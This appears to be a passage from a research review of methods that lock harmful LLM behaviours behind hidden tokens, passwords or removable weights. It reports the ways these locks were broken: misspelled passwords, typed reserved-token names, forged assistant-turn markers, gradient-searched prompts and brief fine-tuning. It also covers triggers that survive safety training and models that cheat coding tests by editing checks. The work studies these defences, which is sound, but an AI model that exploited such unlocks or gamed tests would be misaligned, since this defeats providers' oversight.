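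q is a question, a is its target, and p is the probability that the frozen model, with the two new rows added, gives to the target. E is the average over all the questions. The second term prevents learned embeddings from becoming unusually long, a problem that Hewitt and colleagues had noticed. v stands for each of the two new rows in turn, ‖v‖ is the row's length, and m is the median length of the model's existing input rows. The penalty is zero for a row of length m or less and grows with the square of any excess. Its weight, λ, is 0.1. Together, the two learned vectors take up about 20 kilobytes.

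When the researchers started from "dangerous" instead of "thing", ordinary English triggered the behaviour more easily. For example, Gemma's rate of misaligned answers to typed requests for the trait rose to 23%. A useful word apparently has to be related to the trait but not too close to the English words for it.

### Fine-tuning under the word

The harmful training comes next. With the word's two rows now frozen, Africa and Holmes trained a LoRA add-on φ to minimise

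L(φ) = − Σ log p_{θ+φ}(y | s, x),

where θ stands for the original weights, x for a request, y for the wanted answer and s for the system prompt. In the mixed examples, s is the new token and nothing else. Clean examples fill the other half of the 5,000 training positions. There are 500 distinct ones, which repeat under the four kinds of prompt used in stratified inoculation prompting. The provider then leaves the token's rows out of the model it serves, so no typed text can become that token.

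Using the token alone avoids a weakness that may have affected the quarantine prompts. In one variant, Africa and Holmes used "Produce [new word] in this response." as the whole prompt, then replaced the token with an ordinary stand-in. With the stand-in, Qwen's danger score was 0.71 if the original token had been untrained and 0.12 if it had been a trained word. The untrained version had therefore tied much of the behaviour to the rest of the sentence. All the quarantine prompts placed the token in a sentence, so the sentence itself may have become part of the trigger.

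The large share of clean examples was also necessary. When 250 distinct clean examples filled a quarter of the positions, as in the original stratified method, OLMo gave historical background, the desired trait, in 7.8% of its financial answers. The stratified model, with the same clean examples, did so in 47.2%.

### Typing the English request

To see how easily users could bring the behaviour back by typing a prompt, Africa and Holmes tried each task's English prompt, two paraphrases and two versions with one word changed. They asked eight general questions under each prompt. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, followed by the percentage of ordinary advice that included historical background. "Extra clean" is a stratified model trained with an English prompt and the same larger set of clean examples as the new-word model.

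| Advice | Model | Misaligned: stratified | Misaligned: extra clean | Misaligned: new word | History: stratified | History: extra clean | History: new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Qwen | 32.1 | 27.9 | 0.1 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Sports | Gemma | 19.5 | 14.6 | 5.6 | 77.0 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Sports | OLMo | 12.2 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 48.5 | 58.7 | 48.8 |
| Finance | Qwen | 32.3 | 33.7 | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
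| Finance | Gemma | 26.5 | 22.7 | 3.5 | 75.3 | 84.7 | 75.3 |
| Finance | OLMo | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 47.2 | 53.3 | 26.5 |
| Medical | Qwen | 22.4 | 23.6 | 6.5 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| Medical | Gemma | 14.9 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 89.3 | 96.5 | 94.5 |
| Medical | OLMo | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 54.7 | 57.5 | 14.8 |

OLMo's financial and medical models rarely gave misaligned answers with either method. In the other seven cases, the English request produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified training, and at most 8% of the time after training with the new word. For Qwen on sports, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%. The extra clean examples explain little of this difference, since stratified models trained with them were still almost as easy to trigger.

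Nearly all of the drop comes from replacing English with a token that users can't type, though. The new-word models were never trained on harmful answers under the English prompt, so typing that prompt doesn't supply their trigger. Africa and Holmes also trained a control called the copied token, which went through the same fine-tuning but kept the rows of "thing" unchanged. Averaged over sports and finance, it gave 2.0% misaligned answers under the English request, compared with 1.8% for the trained word.

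Teaching the model the word's meaning made more difference to how well other typed prompts could unlock the behaviour. Africa and Holmes tried 21 such prompts, including translations of the request, descriptions of the trait, malicious personas and strings that look like the token. On sports and finance, the most effective prompt raised the danger score of the new-word models to at most 0.02 above the original model's. The increase was 0.02 to 0.20 for the copied token and 0.17 to 0.51 for the stratified models with extra clean examples. Medical advice was harder to contain, and the most effective prompt raised the new-word models' scores by 0.12 to 0.27.

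The new word also locked away some of the desired trait, mainly in OLMo. Across these subjects and a fourth on aesthetic taste, OLMo gave historical background in 15% to 49% of its answers, compared with about half after stratified training. Models with the copied token learned from the same examples without this drop, so training the word must be the cause. Africa and Holmes found a hint of the reason in the fine-tuned OLMo model, where the word raised the probability of continuations such as "originated" and "Began", which are natural openings for a piece of history. Every harmful example with the word also contained history, so the word seems to have become a trigger for both harmful content and history.

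### Coding tests, sycophancy and harassment

Africa and Holmes tried the method on several other undesired behaviours. It worked well on reward hacking, with the lowest trigger rate and least leakage of the inoculation methods they compared. Results were mixed on coding problems, where the harmful examples were programs written to pass only the test shown in the prompt. When a user asked for such a program, Qwen wrote one 29.7% of the time with the new word and 75.6% after stratified training. For OLMo, the rates were 10.4% and 80.9%. Gemma's rates were closer, at 73.7% and 80.1%. The original Gemma already wrote such programs 96.9% of the time when asked, so there was little new behaviour to lock behind the word.

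Leakage also depended partly on luck in training the word. The researchers trained four words for Qwen in the same way, and leakage on the coding problems ranged from 4% to 14%. They found no reliable way to pick the best word in advance. On sports and finance, different words gave almost the same results.

The method failed on sycophancy. The training examples showed an assistant affirming a user's proposed greatest common divisor. In tests without any trigger, Qwen affirmed wrong answers 27.4% of the time after training with the new word, compared with 17.7% after stratified training and 29.8% with no inoculation. OLMo's rate with the new word was 18.1%, higher than its 14.9% without inoculation. The models had learned to agree with users in ordinary conversation, so hiding the trigger could not help. The frozen models had answered 90% of the word's test questions correctly, so the word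 itself was not obviously at fault.

Harassment was another failure. The models learned from persuasive but insulting replies to posts on a debate forum. When told to write a very mean reply, the new-word models scored between 0.41 and 0.54 for harassment, about twice the score of the stratified models or a little less. The original Qwen and OLMo models scored even higher because they followed the instruction, and a lock can't do much about a behaviour that the model already shows on request. The word was also poorly defined. The harmful reply in each pair was insulting and the clean one was a polite rewrite by a language model, so the two differed in general writing style as well as in harassment. The frozen models never learned to name the difference well.

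### Does the word hide the behaviour or delete it?

Africa and Holmes claim that their method leaves the harmful behaviour in the model and hides it behind an input that typed text can't produce. They support this with five tests on the training data, the control tokens, the model's internal activations, the word's meaning and the fine-tuned weights.

The test of the fine-tuned weights shows most directly that the behaviour survives. When the researchers put the word's row back into the sports models and used the word as the prompt, the danger score rose to 0.52 to 0.55 above the original model's. They also measured how strongly the models preferred reckless answers to safe ones in nats, a unit of log-probability where each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The word increased this preference by 32 to 72 nats, compared with at most 22 for the typed English request. Fine-tuning had therefore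 not deleted the behaviour, and the same is true of the quarantine token.

It is harder to tell whether only the new word can trigger the behaviour. Stratified models trained with the extra clean examples stayed easy to trigger, so those examples don't explain the locking. But an arbitrary new token isn't always safe. The copied control token had the same embedding as "thing", so typing "thing" was almost bound to trigger the behaviour too. It raised Qwen's danger score by 0.47, nearly as much as the token itself (0.52).

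A second, more informative control used a token with random rows that corresponded to no word. Typing the single letter "z" still raised Qwen's danger score to 0.27 above the original model's. With the trained word, the same letter left the score 0.24 below the original model's. The models with untrained tokens seem to have learned to misbehave under any system prompt one token long. None of the four kinds of clean prompt contradicts that rule, because none is a different single token. The wrong passwords in the *dziew* training data provide similar counterexamples, and might make untrained tokens safer too.

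Some models may not need a trained word. In the controls, Gemma did about as well on sports with the random token as with the trained word. Much of the suppression in ordinary use also happened when the word had not been trained. Qwen's danger score on sports was 0.887 without inoculation, 0.122 with the copied token and 0.119 with the trained word. On the coding problems, however, OLMo wrote programs that passed only the shown test 65.6% of the time with the copied token and 5.6% with the trained word.

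Africa and Holmes used a small LoRA to train an English prompt on the same pairs of answers, but this did not bring the same benefit. On sports and finance, leakage hardly changed, while misaligned answers under the typed prompt rose from 17.9% to 25.7%. A stronger link between a prompt and a trait is dangerous when users can type the prompt. The comparison with the new word isn't exact, because the LoRA had over a million parameters and the word had only about 10,000.

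For the test of internal activations, the researchers recorded the model's state under the new word and under about 1,040 typed system prompts, most of them single random tokens. They then calculated

isolation = (distance from the word's state to the nearest typed state) / (median distance from a typed state to its nearest neighbour).

A value near 1 would mean the word lies among the typed prompts. On sports, the values were 7.9 for Qwen, 2.7 for Gemma and 22.4 for OLMo. The researchers scored each typed prompt the same way, and 95% of them were below about 2. The word was separate from the typed prompts in all 12 runs they measured on sports and finance.

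Most of this separation came from fine-tuning. In the original models, before any harmful training, the same words had isolation values of only 3.5, 0.8 and 1.3. This agrees with the evidence from the quarantine token that fine-tuning ties the behaviour to the token. Africa and Holmes suggest that midtraining did worse because it lacked fine-tuning under the trained token, but O'Brien and colleagues did fine-tune their models on harmful advice under the token. A more likely explanation is that their last stage contained no clean examples to contrast with the harmful ones.

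Isolation is limited evidence that nobody can reach the behaviour without the word. A thousand random tokens cover very little of what a person could type. The word was also well separated in the sycophancy models, where the method failed, so separation does not guarantee that a lock works.

The remaining test checks whether the trained word is a disguised synonym, like "lack". In the original models, the English request made reckless answers 4 to 14 nats more likely relative to safe ones. The trained word added 0.6 to 1.6 nats in Qwen and nothing in Gemma. When asked what the sports word meant, Qwen gave answers including "imbalance", "risky" and "careless", while Gemma most often answered "understand" and OLMo most often answered "entity". Typing the models' own synonyms never raised the danger score more than 0.035 above the original model's.

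This result also complicates the usual explanation of inoculation. Tan and colleagues think a prompt works by making the harmful answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The new word barely made those answers less surprising for Qwen or Gemma, yet it suppressed the behaviour about as well as an English prompt. On sports and finance, most of the suppression probably came from the contrast between harmful examples under the word and clean examples under other prompts.

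Stronger searches for typed text recovered part of the behaviour in two of the three models, Gemma and OLMo. The evidence that the method hides the behaviour is therefore better than the evidence that typed text can't unlock it.

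## Blocking the token at deployment, and what blocking leaves open

A provider that runs a locked model on its own servers controls every step between a user's text and the network. Its software joins the system prompt, the user's message and any other material into one input, the tokenizer converts that input into token numbers, and the network looks up the embedding for each number. The provider can block a trigger token at any of these steps.

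### Deleting the password from requests

Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest removing the password from unauthorised users' requests before they reach the model. The provider then needs to control only a filter and can leave the model and its tokenizer unchanged.

Deleting the password from the input text once can create a new copy of it. For example, removing *dziew* from "dzdziewiew" leaves *dziew*. Filtering token numbers instead avoids this, provided that the shortened list goes straight to the network. The filter also has to cover every token that spells the password, with or without a space before it. Because *dziew* begins common Polish words, deleting it may damage legitimate text.

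A filter that checks only the user's message would miss a password in a web page the model reads, an uploaded file, or a result from another program. The filter therefore has to check the complete input just before the network receives it. The *dziew* tests put the password in the system prompt, so they don't show how strongly it would affect the model if it appeared in the middle of a long document.

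The trigger token can also enter the input through the model's own output, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A user might ask the model to write the trigger token, for example. The provider can prevent the model from writing it by setting its probability to zero whenever the model chooses its next token. O'Brien and colleagues count this kind of control as an advantage of using a dedicated token.

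Even a filter that catches every use of the password can't secure a model that other inputs also unlock. Africa and Holmes tried a filter that normalised spelling and then blocked *dziew*. Misspellings and digits in place of letters still unlocked Qwen, and almost any variant unlocked Gemma. The password clause unlocked OLMo even with no password in it.

### Reserved tokens and the serving test

Ordinary text doesn't contain a reserved token, but a user may produce one by typing its written name, which some tokenizers convert into the token. The provider's software therefore has to call the tokenizer in a way that converts these names only in the provider's own template and splits them into ordinary tokens everywhere else. The protection fails if the software joins all the text together first and then converts every name, including those in documents and tool results.

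Lee and colleagues add a restriction on position. Their hazardous-knowledge token works at the start of the assistant's turn, a position that the provider's software fills. They tested what happens when a user adds the token's name to the end of a question instead. In one condition, the model's own tokenizer turned the name into the single trigger token. In the other, a tokenizer without that token split the name into five ordinary pieces. The table gives the share of questions the models refused.

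| Model | Questions | No token | Typed, one token | Typed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hazardous biology | 86.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Virology | 25.3% | 38.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Outside science | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Hazardous biology | 78.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Virology | 24.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Outside science | 0.5% | 99.2% | 21.8% |
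| Phi-4-14B | Hazardous biology | 85.0% | 94.9% | 90.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | Virology | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | Outside science | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Typing the token did not unlock any of the models, probably because fine-tuning had always put it directly before an answer. The models therefore never learned to treat it as permission anywhere else.

But the models also refused more harmless questions, so the higher refusal rates don't mean the lock works better. On Qwen, splitting the name cut accuracy on virology from 45.2% to 15.7%. With the typed token, Llama refused nearly every question outside science. Someone who planted the token's name in a shared document might therefore be able to stop a model from answering questions about that document. Lee and colleagues tested only names typed into questions, so this attack is untested.

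The restriction on position fails if a user can write at the start of the assistant's turn. Some services might openly let customers supply the first words of an answer. A user could also type the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by the token's name. If the tokenizer converts both into the actual tokens, the result looks like something the provider's software wrote. The serving test did not include this attack.

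### Serving the model without the embedding

Africa and Holmes leave the new word's rows out of the model they serve, so typed text, documents and tool results can't produce the word, even if the rest of the software has bugs. The provider only has to keep the rows private. Removing them had almost no side effects, and misalignment rates changed by at most about one percentage point in the models that Africa and Holmes checked. To serve authorised users, a provider would need either a second copy of the model that includes the rows or software that can add them when required.

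This blocks the word completely, but other inputs may still bring out the behaviour. Africa and Holmes looked for such inputs with a gradient search, which uses a model's weights to improve a prompt step by step. They began with a 20-token system prompt. At each step, they tried 64 single-token replacements and kept the one that most favoured reckless answers over safe ones. After 250 steps, they measured how often the model gave dangerous advice that a novice might believe.

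| Advice | Model | Original model | Stratified, extra clean examples | New word, rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Qwen | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Sports | Gemma | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Sports | OLMo | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| Finance | Qwen | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Finance | Gemma | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| Finance | OLMo | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |

The prompts that the search found asked for bad advice outright, with fragments such as "WRONG advice" among unreadable tokens. None of them substituted for the missing word by putting the model into an internal state close to the one that the word produces. The original models often answered such prompts with absurd advice, while the fine-tuned models had learned to make the advice sound sincere. A filter for strange or openly harmful requests might catch these prompts.

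An attacker may not need the weights of the served model, but would still need a similar model to search for prompts with. Prompts that Africa and Holmes found using the stratified Gemma models also produced believable dangerous advice on the new-word Gemma models, 44% of the time for sports and 41% for finance.

The 21 ordinary typed prompts had barely raised the danger scores of the new-word models on sports and finance. On the stricter measure, which counts only believable advice, one prompt raised Gemma's rate on sports by 37 percentage points. That prompt described an adrenaline coach who thinks safety rules ruin extreme sports. The effect on Qwen and OLMo was at most four points. Africa and Holmes designed this measure after seeing the gradient-search results, so it is an exploratory check, but it addresses the harm a provider would care about.

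The models with these token locks are research models. Africa and Holmes describe commercial use only of plain inoculation prompting. Citing Anthropic's risk reports, they say it was used in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview. Neither is an example of a provider holding a secret token that unlocks a deployed model.

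### Leakage, released weights and fine-tuning customers

Blocking a token has no effect on behaviour that appears without it. In the serving test, Qwen failed to refuse 13.7% of the hazardous questions when the token was absent, and it answered 10.1% of them correctly. For the same reason, hiding the new word did not help against sycophancy. Across Africa and Holmes's tasks, this leakage was higher where fine-tuning had moved a model's normal behaviour further towards the trait. A provider has to measure leakage separately, because no improvement to the filter or the tokenizer will reduce it.

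Releasing the weights removes most of the protection. Whoever runs the model can put the token back into the input, or find a secret token by trying the whole vocabulary. If the developer has withheld the new word's rows, the attacker can't simply insert the word. Africa and Holmes restricted their gradient search to printable text, but someone with the weights could still search over embeddings directly, including ones that correspond to no text. They could also edit the weights to remove refusals, or fine-tune the model. Lee and colleagues say that an open release would need further defences that act on the weights.

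A customer who can fine-tune a model through the provider's service has much of the same power as someone who has the weights. The password-locked models of 2024 showed that fine-tuning on a few good answers without the password can be enough to unlock a model. The customer doesn't have to know the password, or even that a lock exists. The provider could check customers' training data for the locked behaviour, but so few examples are needed that there is little to detect.

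### Why a lock can survive later training

It may seem odd that a few examples can open a lock while long training leaves it intact. The outcome depends on whether the examples show the locked behaviour without its trigger. A small calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose the probability of the behaviour is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = b + βP,

where P is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If b = −4 and β = 8, the behaviour appears 1.8% of the time without the trigger and 98.2% of the time with it.

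Let y be 1 for a training example that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. The slope of the training error is p − y with respect to b and (p − y)P with respect to β. If later training never includes the trigger, P is always 0, so training changes b but not β.

An example of good behaviour without the trigger has a slope of 0.018, because the model already behaves well there. An example of the locked behaviour without the trigger has a slope of −0.982, so it moves b about 55 times as far, in the opposite direction. To open the lock, these examples must raise b from −4 to 0, where the behaviour appears half the time without the trigger. To disable the trigger, good examples must lower b from −4 to −8, where the behaviour appears only half the time with the trigger, and each example moves b less as b falls. With the same small step size, disabling the trigger takes about 590 times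 as many examples as opening the lock.

A real network uses many of the same weights with and without the trigger, so later training could weaken a lock even if the trigger never appears in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues saw something similar when training on 10,000 harmless examples removed most of the misalignment that a coding prompt had triggered. Ordinary wording like that may resemble prompts in the later data, but a rare token probably won't.

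Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that planted triggers can survive standard safety training. More recently, Lee and colleagues took a locked Qwen2.5-14B that wrote its answers out in full and trained it further to refuse jailbreak prompts. It then answered 1.3% of the hazardous questions correctly without the token and 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model's 42.7%. A model that had only ever had refusal training scored below 1% with or without the token after the same extra round. The lock therefore survived training that made the model safer in ordinary use, although the test covered only one round of training on one model.

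This persistence is useful to a provider that wants to keep access for authorised users, but it is a problem for one that wants the behaviour gone, because further safety training can improve every ordinary test score while leaving the trigger working.

Reinforcement learning could preserve the lock or weaken it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues evaluated their locked models straight after supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't cover later reinforcement learning. If the reward penalises the undesired trait and the trigger never appears, the calculation above suggests that the lock would mostly survive. But if the trait earns reward, as cheating on a test can, even slight leakage is dangerous. A model that shows a trait 1.8% of the time will show it in about 12 of 640 answers, and rewarding those 12 amounts to training on demonstrations of the trait without the password.

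### Inoculation adapters

A developer can avoid text triggers by putting the undesired trait into a removable set of weights. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inoculation Adapters*. They first train a LoRA add-on on examples of the undesired trait alone. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second add-on on the mixed examples. Finally, they discard the first add-on and keep the second. Like an inoculation prompt, the frozen add-on already makes the undesired trait likely, so the second add-on has less to learn.

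An inoculation adapter works even for behaviour that no prompt can bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that moved the first letter of each word forward seven places in the alphabet, the second eight, and so on, so *oui* became *vcr*. The model could not write this cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though all the French in that training was in cipher.

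Riché and colleagues also tried prompts that had triggered suppressed behaviour after plain inoculation, such as denials of the inoculation prompt and sentences with the same structure. The basic adapter produced no new triggers of this kind in three test cases. An automated search through long conversations also found none, which they call weak evidence. They also built versions with gates, which are learned factors that turn the adapter up or down for each token. The gated versions kept more of the desired trait but allowed some unexpected triggers to return, especially when the gates controlled both add-ons.

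The basic adapter strongly suppressed the undesired trait across nine test cases, but it preserved less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting did. The confidence intervals were too wide to establish how much better the adapters were overall. One possible reason for the loss of the desired trait is that the model ties whatever it learns to the presence of any meaningful adapter, much as it can tie everything to a fixed prompt. In a control that supports this explanation, training with an adapter for an unrelated trait also weakened both the desired and undesired traits.

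### Deleting the parameters that learned the trait

GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning, sorts the training updates instead of preparing an adapter in advance. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two small branches to every layer, one to retain and one to forget. A monitor, such as a keyword detector, flags examples that show the undesired behaviour. If U is the unflagged examples in a batch, F the flagged ones and L the training loss, the updates follow the gradients

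retain branch: ∇[L(U) + 0·L(F)]

forget branch: ∇[L(U) + 2·L(F)].

Flagged examples therefore change only the forget branch, which the developer deletes after training. Ward and colleagues usually also train the retain branch alone on a few suitable tasks, so that the model still works without the forget branch.

GRAFT can work even when the monitor misses some kinds of cheating. In one reinforcement-learning test, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and returned a solution and the test that checked it. The model could cheat in several ways, but the monitor recognised only tests that always passed. Penalising flagged answers taught the model to remove a rule from the test instead, which it did in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of answers during training. Deleting the forget branch cut all cheating to nearly zero, and the model solved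 about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

The model didn't need to discover other cheats because the detectable one already earned the reward. That explanation can't cover supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed in advance. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget branch may also act as an inoculation adapter that develops during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts, about half of which contained cheating, and flagged only a fifth of the cheating ones. When a prompt told the resulting model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. Models trained only on honest transcripts cheated about 30% of the time under that prompt. Without the prompt, models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage there. The comparison used only one training run per method, and developers don't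 always want a model to ignore an instruction.

Africa and Holmes compared both methods with token-based inoculation on extreme-sports advice. Leakage ranges from 0 to 1, and "history" is the percentage of answers that include historical background, the desired trait.

| Method | Leakage: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | History: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 0.769 | 0.425 | 89.7 | 94.5 | 49.5 |
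| Inoculation adapter | 0.321 | 0.220 | 0.320 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.244 | 96.2 | 77.0 | 48.5 |
| New word | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.216 | 98.5 | 89.2 | 48.8 |
| GRAFT | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.112 | 89.2 | 12.7 | 75.7 |

The inoculation adapter almost eliminated the desired trait, a much worse result than expected from Riché and colleagues' own tests. It also left Gemma responsive to typed English requests for dangerous advice, and 44.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 38.7% after training without inoculation. Riché and colleagues had looked for prompts that trigger the trait without asking for it, so an adapter that passes their test may still leave a model that follows harmful requests.

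GRAFT leaked less than the new word in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and subject in the main tests. Gradient search brought out believable dangerous advice from GRAFT's models at most 2.5% of the time. On financial advice, however, these models generally showed less of the desired trait, which was giving historical background. Qwen gave it in 85% of answers with GRAFT and 98.5% with the new word, and Gemma in 8% and 75%. OLMo was the exception, at 94% with GRAFT and 27% with the new word. The harmful examples also contained history, so deleting the branch that learned from them probably deleted some of the history too.

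GRAFT was also harder to train. Every Gemma run failed at Ward and colleagues' learning rate, so Africa and Holmes tuned the rate for each model. Three of the 11 combinations in their further tests still broke down. GRAFT was designed for cases where the developer misses some harmful examples, but Africa and Holmes flagged all of them, so their comparison can't show how the methods would rank in those cases.

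The forget branch can also serve as a key. On sports, all three models scored about 0.87 for danger with the branch attached and no special prompt, and at most 0.11 without it. A provider could attach the branch only for authorised users. Unlike a token lock, this would also keep the separated parameters out of released weights. But the comparison tested only prompt attacks, so it doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the trait.

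### The cases side by side

The table lists the locks and related methods by what brings out the behaviour. "Not intended" means researchers built the model to study it and had no plan to keep the trigger from users.

| Case | Trigger | Contrast in training | Way of blocking | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues | Phrase around the problem | Weak answers with a wrong password or none | Not intended | A few good answers without the password open it |
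| Cedar, Taylor and colleagues | String of reserved tokens | Weak answers without the string | Not intended | One correct demonstration opens it |
| Gaperon's French trigger | Three Latin words | Ordinary text without them | Not intended | Most reorderings of the words still work |
| Plain inoculation, Tan and colleagues | English request | None | Leave the request out after training | Related, opposite and some harmless prompts work |
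| Formatting trigger, Saxena | Instruction to use certain tags | None needed for medical advice | Not intended | Rewordings work; financial advice leaks |
| Stratified inoculation, Dymkiewicz and colleagues | English request | Clean examples under varied prompts | Leave the request out after training | Anyone can type the request |
| *dziew* lock, Dymkiewicz and colleagues | One token within an English request | Clean examples with a wrong password or none | Delete the token from the input | Altered spellings work in some models; in OLMo, so does the password clause with no password |
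| Token Inoculation, Lee and colleagues | New token before the answer | Refusals of the same questions without it | Only the serving software writes the token | Refuses some harmless biology; no protection for released weights |
| Quarantine token, O'Brien and colleagues | New token in the system prompt | Documents that describe good behaviour elsewhere; no clean advice | Leave the token out and stop the model writing it | Related English words work; misalignment remains without any cue |
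| New word, Africa and Holmes | New token as the whole prompt | Paired answers, then clean examples under varied prompts | Serve the model without the word's rows | Gradient search works on two of three models; fails on sycophancy and harassment |
| Inoculation adapter, Riché and colleagues | Removable weights | None in the basic version | Discard the adapter | Can lose most of the desired trait; English requests may still work |
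| GRAFT, Ward and colleagues | Removable weights | Flagged examples update only the forget branch | Delete the forget branch | Can lose the desired trait; some training runs break down |
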